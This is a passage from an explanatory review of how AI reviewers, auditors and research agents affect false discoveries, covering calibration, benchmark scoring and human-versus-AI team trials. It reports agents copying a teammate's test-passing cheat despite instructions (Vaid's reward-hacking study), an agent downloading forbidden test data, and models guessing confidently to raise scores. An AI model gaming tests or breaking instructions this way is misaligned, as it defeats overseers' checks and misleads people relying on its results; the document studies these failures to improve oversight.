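Skepthical's lead is less secure. When GPT-5.5 had detailed instructions, Skepthical was significantly ahead in astrophysics but not in machine learning. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% and 76.1%, about level with Skepthical in both fields.

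Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reader can locate and confirm. They didn't test whether reviewers notice a missing control group, a confounded comparison or an analysis chosen for its result. So a reviewer that finds 80% of the planted errors could still pass most false findings that come from searching. A person checked the judges' detection decisions for only one paper.

### When the objection is wrong

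Zubeldia and colleagues used the unaltered papers to measure how often AI reviewers raise false alarms, counting the objections that their judges found clearly wrong. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of objections that are false, not the share of false claims that pass a check.

For most of the reviewers, fewer than 10% of objections were false. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and 2.8% of them were false. But across the stronger systems, 30% of objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. Objections to the mathematics made up half of all the false objections.

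Skepthical's own mathematics module judged which mathematical objections were false, so some of those figures could reflect the module's mistakes. Objections that the judges rated "ambiguous" didn't count as false.

The share of false objections can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer of them. On machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 objections (9%) were false with the short request, compared with 9 of 69 (13%) with the detailed instructions. The share rose because the detailed instructions also removed many correct objections.

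A correct objection may leave a paper's conclusions unchanged. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, looked for objections that would change them. An agent fully reproduced 579 findings from 20 published studies based on a large American cancer registry. Other agents then proposed and ran alternative analyses that they classed as defensible, such as a different definition of the patient group.

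A model scored from 1 to 9 how much each alternative affected the paper's conclusions. A score of 7 or more meant that a main conclusion had reversed, lost its support or needed a major qualification. Of the 579 findings, 55 (9.5%) scored 7 or more.

A coauthor with medical expertise then examined ten of the high-scoring cases in depth. Nine did not establish a consequential change, and the tenth needed further statistical advice. In two of the nine, the alternative analysis changed the result but was probably less defensible than the original. In one of these, an agent replaced the registry's category for bone cancers with a list of body sites. This added 3,974 records and made an improvement in survival statistically significant, but it also changed which diseases the study covered. The other seven objections only slightly qualified the conclusions, and in at least one case the paper already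 included similar caveats.

One person judged only ten cases, so the share of high-scoring objections that establish nothing could be as low as about 55% even if the ten were typical. But another part of the study supports the same finding. Two agents independently analysed each paper's research question, and none of the 39 comparable reports contradicted the paper's central conclusion.

Of the 55 findings, 41 were each flagged by only one of the six combinations of model and method. Liu and colleagues conclude that different agents find complementary problems. But false alarms would also differ between agents, and the expert's results make them at least as likely an explanation.

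### What the critic can see

A critic with no access to the underlying work can miss errors that would be obvious in the records. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, using a system of the same name that does research over many rounds and stores each query, result and version of the code in an organised trace. They took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and changed 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol to identify the altered claims, and repeated the test with five different sets of alterations.

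They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really were altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and nothing else, and low if either precision or recall is low. An auditor that flagged 24 of the 25 altered claims and one unaltered claim would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.96.

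The auditor's average F1 was 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67, since its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. The auditor with only the report must therefore have missed most of the 25 altered claims. Flagging four of them with no false alarms, for example, gives an F1 of 0.28.

If an agent measures 44% and the report gives 59%, the wrong number may still fit the rest of the text. Telling a critic to be more suspicious could make it flag more claims, but a critic that sees only the report would have little basis for choosing the right ones.

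A trace is less useful if it is hard to search. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on Kosmos, another AI research system, and on an ordinary coding agent, and auditors did worse with both sets of records. In one Kosmos report, the researchers had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file that held the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the model had been chosen and evaluated on the same data. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

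Access to sources also helps only if the critic uses it. In Zubeldia's audit, Claude Code could download the papers a manuscript cited, but when given detailed instructions it never did so for the astrophysics manuscripts, and it found 27% of their citation errors. Skepthical, which was required to retrieve the cited papers, found 47%. The requirement gave Skepthical no advantage on machine learning manuscripts, where the models apparently knew the literature better.

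The corrupted-claim test favours DiscoveryAgent's design because every altered claim contradicted something in the trace. Queen and colleagues note that the test measures whether an auditor can find such contradictions, not whether the research is correct.

A trace can still expose some flaws in the research itself. When an auditor examined an earlier DiscoveryAgent project on proteins, it found that some of the predictions came from a file of test data that the agent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers went back to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later rounds. In a small experiment, similar auditors also helped people find planted errors.

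### Critics with the same blind spots

Even a critic with full access may repeat the proposer's mistakes, since models often make the same errors. A common precaution is to give each result to a fresh agent that took no part in producing it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) did this with large groups of agents doing open-ended research in optimisation and physical science. A fresh agent isn't committed to the argument and hasn't seen the steps that led to it, but if it runs on the same model, it may still accept the same wrong step.

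Koren's project shows why agreement between such agents is hard to interpret. Two separate runs, one a single proof and the other a project with several agents, arrived at the same formula for how one course enrolment affects the accuracy of everyone's adjusted grades. Koren treats this as a kind of replication, but both runs used Claude Opus 4.8, so a shared error could have produced the agreement. Koren suggests deriving the formula again with a different model. In the adversarial pair, the critic came from another company, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

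Human reviewers lose their independence if they rely on the same model. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Jessica Hullman describes a wave of apparently AI-written reviews in late 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI detector gave about half of the reviews of Hullman's submissions a score above 50%. When reviewers start from the same AI summary, their errors become correlated, so three reports may give an editor little more evidence than one.

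Hullman argues that the conference should run validated AI checks itself, once per paper, and give reviewers any results that are open to dispute. Reviewers could then focus on questions that a program can't settle, such as whether the work matters. An editor would no longer mistake one model's opinion for several people's, although the AI checks still wouldn't be independent of one another.

### Rejected work that other agents copy

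A bad result that is rejected stays out of the final report but can still influence whoever sees it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

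Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in a shared record.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record. The record nearly always labelled that cheat as rejected. When Vaid showed agents identical cheats with different labels, most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

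Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats both because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but the method stays in the record.

This makes the reviewer's job harder, because more of the work it receives is bad. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of honest submissions and 70% of cheats, like the weak check in the report's first table. If 7% of submissions are cheats, they make up about 6% of what the reviewer accepts. If 34% are cheats, they make up about 29%, even though the reviewer's pass rates haven't changed.

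Warnings from honest agents prevented cheating better than rejection did. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two warnings. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. New agents that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose first record had been empty.

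The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with a test that only a cheat could pass, so a rejected statistical analysis may not spread in the same way. A research pipeline could reduce the risk by keeping rejected work out of the files other agents read, while leaving it in the trace for auditors.

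### Falsification first and its cost

Fa and Culjak want attempts at refutation to become a standard part of any claim that an agent helps produce from existing data. They argue that when an agent analyses a fixed dataset, each new analysis can add another plausible story, because no new experiment rules any of them out. In software, by contrast, running the agent's program exposes many of the mistakes, so each attempt narrows the options.

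Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but doing it properly took time they could spend on the next paper. Fa and Culjak argue that agents remove this excuse, since an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce the best objections to it just as easily. They propose that authors submit a runnable version of their analysis and that reviewers use an agent to try to refute the main claim. A claim that survives would still be a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

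Fa and Culjak propose this but didn't measure how many false claims it would stop or how many true ones it would discard. Their demonstration shows how it might discard a true one. One of their two agents had instructions to find no link between vitamin D and depression, and it found none. If the link is real, that agent argued convincingly against a true claim.

A critic can search through analyses just as a proposer can. Suppose an effect is real and each test has 80% power, so a test misses the effect 20% of the time. A critic who runs five independent tests and reports any failure as a refutation would reject 67% of true findings. Tests on the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the problem is the same as in p-hacking. The critic can address it in similar ways, by fixing the tests in advance or reporting all of them, including those the claim passed.

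The number of true findings lost also depends on how objections are handled. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of the false findings in the worked example and 40% of the true ones. A journal could drop every finding that draws an objection, or have an expert judge each objection first. Suppose the expert upholds 90% of the objections to false findings and mistakenly upholds 25% of the objections to true ones.

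| Rule | True findings kept | False findings kept | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Drop every finding that draws an objection | 48 | 9 | 16% |
| Have an expert judge each objection | 72 | 12.6 | 15% |

In this illustrative example, the false discovery rate is nearly the same under both rules, but dropping every challenged finding loses 32 true findings, while having an expert judge the objections loses eight. A low false discovery rate therefore isn't enough to judge a review process.

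Expert judgement is the part of review that takes the most time. Koren had to check the algebra behind each of Codex's objections, and Liu and colleagues' expert examined only ten cases. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks, even though a fresh agent had already reviewed every result. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

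## Rules against confident wording without evidence

Experts can't check every claim, so readers often rely on the wording to decide which to trust. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence, as Teigen and Juanchich recount in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (2024). A language model can write confidently about anything, even without evidence.

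Performed certainty is confident wording that isn't backed by evidence a reader could check. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. Even a true claim can be performed certainty, as when an agent writes that an effect "holds in every subgroup" and is right, but leaves no record of testing the subgroups. *The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) uses "confidence laundering" for a closely related fault, in which a model turns uncertainty into unjustified certainty.

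### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Its stated confidence is how sure its words or numbers make it sound, and the reader's belief is the probability the reader then assigns to the answer. Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a source is well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

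Rules about wording can help if a model's internal confidence is accurate but its writing expresses no doubt. If the internal confidence is itself wrong, the rules can't help much, because the model has no reliable estimate of its uncertainty to report.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured a model's confidence in its answers separately from readers' confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". People then saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. In an illustration from the paper, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46% and the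 reader assigns it 95%.

### What confident wording does to readers

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers then varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

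The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

Stating confidence as a number doesn't necessarily help. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in their training data. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% (OpenAI's o1) to 60% (GPT-3.5). They stated similar levels of confidence even though some were much more accurate than others. People who answered the same kind of question were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

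In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. It also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. Adding the stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. People who had been unsure of their own answers were affected most.

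These models are well behind today's, whose confidence may be better calibrated. The participants' reactions are more likely to still apply, because they show how people respond to a number they can't check.

In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich found that people often trusted a statement less when the speaker called it certain than when the speaker simply made it. In one study, a man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. Of the participants, 58% thought the first man sounded more confident. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that saying "I am certain" implies that someone might disagree and that the claim rests on judgement. Participants found "It is certain" more credible than "I am certain".

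The word "certain" can also make a number less precise. Most participants took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. The speakers in these studies were people, and readers may react differently to a model.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to both main stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

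Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers also want high benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

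Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting four right. At one point per correct answer, the model that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60, even though the guesses include 36 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and scoring its answers as follows:

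- Right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- Wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the threshold.

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 75%, the cautious model in the example keeps its 60 points, while the guesser drops to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

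Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question. Otherwise, one model may answer more often than another only because it assumes a smaller penalty for errors, and no single ranking is fair to both. Stating the threshold also lets an auditor raise it and check that the model makes fewer errors. They add that access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still score higher by guessing when a search finds nothing.

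Asking an agent for a compelling finding, as in Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials, can create a similar incentive, because reporting no effect does little to meet the request.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A threshold scores only the choice between answering and abstaining. The Brier score also measures how good a stated probability is. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

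Suppose the evidence warrants 60% confidence in a claim. The average scores for stating 95% and 60% are:

- Stating 95%: 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.3625
- Stating 60%: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

If a claim has probability p of being true and someone states the probability as q, the average Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Overstating 60% as 95% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, and understating 95% as 60% adds the same amount, so excessive caution worsens the score too.

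A source can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In the worked example, 80 of the 125 accepted findings are true. An agent that stated 64% confidence in every one would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.23, but it wouldn't help readers choose among them. If the agent ran the strong check, which passes 72 true findings and 9 false ones, it could state 89% for the 81 that passed and 18% for the 44 that failed. It would still be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would improve to 0.12 because the check gave it new evidence.

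### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

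The company's "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate:

Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Of every 100 questions Astra didn't answer correctly, it answered 59 wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 41. The rate leaves out every question Astra got right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

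In late October, the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but it guessed more often when it lacked the answer.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The benchmark's main score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The table also shows how the same answers would score at a threshold of 90%, which subtracts nine points for each wrong answer. Some figures are approximate because they come from rounded rates and scores.

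| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 29 |

Carbon scores highest with the lower penalty, and Argon scores highest with the higher one. Opus gives the most correct answers, but with a penalty of 9 it would score below zero, which is what a model that never answered would get. However, the models weren't told about that penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

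Newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The September figures came from an earlier set of questions. In October, the company released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy.

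The benchmark tests whether a model recognises the limits of its memory. A research agent can look up a fact or run a test, so its guessing rate is weak evidence of how many of its findings are false. But the rate shows how the model behaves when it lacks an answer and is explicitly allowed to say so.

### Rules a research team can adopt

A team can require every claim to link to specific evidence, such as a run, a line of output or a passage in a source. A link to a whole paper or a folder of results leaves most of the searching to the reader. A script can enforce part of this rule by rejecting claims with no matching record.

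Teams can also allow a verdict of "undetermined". Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes requiring it when an AI system lacks adequate evidence in a high-stakes domain. Under this "assertibility constraint", the system may assert or deny a claim only if it can provide a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge, which might contain cited records and a computation that others can audit. Otherwise, it must answer "Undetermined" and give a reason.

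The constraint is inspired by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can construct a proof of it. Jülich argues that a system limited to "yes" and "no" can't meet this standard in general. To answer every question in its field with a valid certificate, the system would need a method for settling all of them. Empirical research has no such method, so some questions have to remain undetermined.

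The verdict describes the evidence for a claim, not the claim itself. A claim can move from "undetermined" to "asserted" when new evidence becomes public, but not just because the model becomes more confident. This is the main difference from Kalai and colleagues' rule. Under their rule with a 90% threshold, a model that is 95% sure should answer even if it can't show why, while under Jülich's constraint it should not answer.

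In research, the certificate's advantage over a model's internal confidence is that readers can examine it. But what can be asserted depends on what counts as a certificate. In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D example, each agent had a defensible analysis of real data, so one could assert the link and the other could deny it. If the result also had to hold up under other defensible analyses, the question would be left undetermined.

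A third possible rule is to attach a numerical confidence to each claim and score it later. The confidence has to be about an event the team can observe, because the team rarely learns for certain whether a finding is true. For example, an agent could state an 80% chance that the effect will be significant and in the same direction in a new sample of a given size.

Gross overconfidence can be detected from a few predictions. If an agent gives 20 independent predictions a 95% chance each and only 12 come true, a well-calibrated agent would do that badly about three times in a million. Telling 95% accuracy from 90% takes well over 100 predictions. Even then, the record applies only to similar claims. An agent that predicts reruns of its code well may still be bad at predicting replications.

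Finally, an editor or a program can remove confident words such as "clearly", "robust" and "proves" when nothing supports them. Teigen and Juanchich's results suggest that readers may find "the treatment works" more convincing than "the treatment clearly works", so the editor needs to replace the word with the evidence or its limits instead of only deleting it.

The evidence for GPT-6-Luna's finding about immigration doesn't support the wording "Immigration clearly reduces support for the welfare state." A better version is longer but includes details the reader can check: "Of six measures of welfare support, the agent chose to lead with support for the unemployed, which was lower where immigration was higher (p = 0.012, or about 0.03 after correcting for that choice)."

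### How the rules can fail

None of these researchers compared the number of false findings with and without such rules. They studied readers' beliefs, answers to factual questions and the incentives that scores create. Their results give reasons to expect the rules to help, but no estimate of how much the rules would lower the false discovery rate.

Links to evidence can persuade people without making them better judges. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people checked claims using retrieved text, a model's explanation or both. When they judged wrongly, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw retrieved text were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, whether they were right or wrong. Kelly makes a similar point about rules that require a certain number of sources, since irrelevant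 sources can make an answer look more official. A useful check on the first rule is to open a random sample of links and count how many support the claim.

Writers can also hedge for show. If an agent writes "may" in every sentence, the word doesn't help the reader tell true claims from false ones. A warning that "further research is needed" has the same problem. A useful hedge names a specific weakness, such as a small sample or a result that disappears when one country is left out.

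Even specific warnings can leave the error rate unchanged. In the simulated trials with no effects, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 opened most of their reports of significant findings with a concrete reason for doubt, but the findings were still false. A rule that only made Luna add such a warning would have improved its reports but left its false positive rate at 98%.

Better wording protects readers only if they act on it. Suppose a team uses the strong check from the worked example to choose its verbs. It writes "shows" for the 81 findings that pass, of which 11% are false, and "suggests" for the 44 that fail, of which 82% are false. The false discovery rate is 11% for a reader who relies only on the "shows" findings, but it is still 36% if the reader ignores the difference or a news story drops the word "suggests".

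An "undetermined" verdict can also hide selective reporting. An agent could accept weak evidence for a welcome result but call an unwelcome one undetermined because other explanations are possible. An agent in Miao and colleagues' persona experiment applied a similar double standard when it added controls only after an unwelcome result. The team therefore has to decide what evidence each verdict requires before it sees the results.

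Strict standards also exclude true findings. If a team in the worked example requires a smaller p-value from the same data, it accepts fewer false findings but also fewer true ones. In the last two columns of the table, each true finding adds one point, and each false one subtracts one point in one column and nine in the other.

| Threshold | True findings accepted | False findings accepted | False discovery rate | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
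|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% | 35 | −325 |
| p < 0.005 | 50 | 4.5 | 8% | 45 | 9 |
| p < 0.001 | 31 | 0.9 | 3% | 30 | 23 |

If a false finding does as much harm as a true one does good, the middle threshold is best. If it does nine times as much harm, the strictest is best, even though it misses 69 of the 100 true hypotheses. A team that cares only about keeping the false discovery rate low would choose the strictest threshold in both cases.

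The team loses fewer true findings if it retests the results it labels "undetermined". Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 excludes about 30 true findings and 40 false ones. Roughly 43% of this group are true, compared with 10% of the original hypotheses, so they are good candidates for retesting. If the team retests them on fresh samples with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, it recovers about 24 true findings and accepts two false ones. This brings the total to 74 true findings, with a false discovery rate still about 8%.

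## Human-only teams compared with teams that use AI

People do much of the checking in research pipelines, and many of them now work with a language model. In AI-assisted teams, people do the work with a model's help, while in AI-led teams the model does it with minimal human guidance. Most experiments comparing these teams with human-only teams have studied how well they check existing research, so they provide little evidence about which teams make more false discoveries in their own research.

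### A randomised trial with 103 teams

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. At seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the organisers randomly grouped participants into teams of about three, then randomly assigned 33 teams to be human-only, 35 to be AI-assisted and 35 to be AI-led.

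Each team received a published social-science article with its data and code. The team had seven hours to reproduce the article's key numbers by rerunning the code, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses of the data). The events used twelve articles in total. The organisers had already reproduced the key numbers and knew of coding errors that weren't yet public.

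Human-only teams couldn't use any AI tool. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article or looking at the data or code themselves. If ChatGPT couldn't run an analysis, these teams could run its code on their own computers. The organisers trusted the teams to follow these rules.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
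|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the key numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Reported running two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

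An error counts as major if it could affect the article's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable. A robustness check counts as good if it is clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the study's design.

AI-led teams did worse than both other groups on most outcomes. Human-only and AI-assisted teams got similar results, except that human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors. The trial can't rule out moderate differences between these two groups on the other outcomes. For example, the 95% interval for the effect of AI assistance on the reproduction rate runs from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 11.

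### How firm the difference in major errors is

In a simple comparison, the difference in major errors between human-only and AI-assisted teams is barely significant (p = 0.049). Adjusting for team size, seniority, event and software lowers the p-value to 0.006. A Bonferroni correction for the seven outcomes in the main analysis would raise 0.006 to about 0.04.

A few very successful teams probably account for much of the human-only average, because the standard deviation among all human-only teams was 2.57, well above their mean of 1.70. Human-only teams that worked in Stata, a statistics program popular with economists, found significantly more major errors than all other groups.

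Brodeur and colleagues also calculated the share of already known errors that each team missed, which averaged 85%. The differences they report imply about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. The four-point gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance.

With shares this small, none of the teams could lower a false discovery rate by much. Suppose each false finding in the worked example rests on one such error, and a team rejects a finding only if it catches the error. The false discovery rate would fall from 36% to between 30% and 35% for all three kinds of team.

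Each team also reported an average of 0.68 errors that didn't exist. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that AI led to more false reports. But they compared the number of false reports per team, and AI-led teams found so few real errors that a larger share of their reports may have been false.

A rough calculation supports this. The regression results imply about 0.73 false reports per human-only team, 0.37 per AI-assisted team and 0.95 per AI-led team. If the table's error counts include only real errors, about 21% of human-only teams' reports were false, compared with 15% for AI-assisted teams and 51% for AI-led teams. These percentages are false discovery rates for a narrow kind of claim, that a piece of code contains a mistake. They are too imprecise to show whether human-only or AI-assisted teams did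 better.

### What the 2024 tools and rules could show

In April 2025, the organisers held six focus groups with 25 participants, who already knew the main results. Members of AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small tasks, such as writing routine code and locating files, and had kept control of the analysis. They said it had sped up their work, although their teams reproduced the results no faster than human-only teams. Members of AI-led teams described false lines of reasoning, long debugging loops and a model that could process only part of the material.

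The teams used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and later GPT-4o. ChatGPT could run Python, but the articles' code was in Stata or R. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), notes that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, couldn't process files and was therefore of little use to AI-led teams.

The rules for AI-led teams probably made these problems worse. The teams could adjust file paths themselves, but they couldn't look at the article, code or data to see what had gone wrong. The 37% therefore reflects these limits on the people operating the chatbot, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what AI could do.

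Motivation may also have differed between the two kinds of team. Every participant became a coauthor regardless of how well their team did. People in human-only teams may have tried harder because the result reflected their own skill, while people with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. That could explain part of the difference in major errors, but the same difference in motivation could also arise in ordinary research.

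### Eight reviewers and an audit agent

A later and much smaller experiment found a large benefit from AI. Queen and colleagues, who also tested whether an automated auditor could find corrupted claims with and without a trace, gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find errors in an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations.

The paper contained 36 planted errors that misrepresented the code or logs. A language model had suggested 75 errors, and the researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in an hour.

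Four randomly chosen reviewers received the paper and the code but couldn't use AI. The other four also received the trace and an audit agent, which could search all this material and answer questions about it but couldn't change anything.

| Result | Paper and code, no AI | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
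| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many valid errors, but the group without AI had only one match, and a second would have halved the ratio. With four people per group, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.03 even if every reviewer with the agent beat every reviewer without it. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but its size is very uncertain. Reviewers with the agent also missed about 90% of the planted errors.

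The findings that matched no planted error may still have been correct. An AI-written paper may contain real mistakes that nobody planted, and the reviewers could also raise the kind of objection a conference referee would. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many false alarms either group raised.

The study also can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the trace, because the same four people received both. Some of the planted errors may have been hard for any reviewer to find without the trace. A third group with the trace but no AI, and a fourth with an ordinary AI tool but no trace, would have shown which mattered.

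The people who ran the experiment had built the system and chose the errors. A language model that was not told which group each reviewer was in matched the findings to the planted errors, and it gave the same result in all five runs for 53 of the 54 findings. Biased scoring is therefore a smaller concern than the choice of errors, which suited a tool made for searching records.

The reviewers questioned and directed the agent rather than simply passing on what it told them. In one session, the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew its objection. In another, a reviewer asked the agent to audit the methods and learned that the paper misstated the numerical precision used in the code.

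### How far agents have come since 2024

Agents can now do much of what the AI-led teams struggled with. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. An agent receives a paper's data and code, with identifying details removed, and has to produce a particular result without human help.

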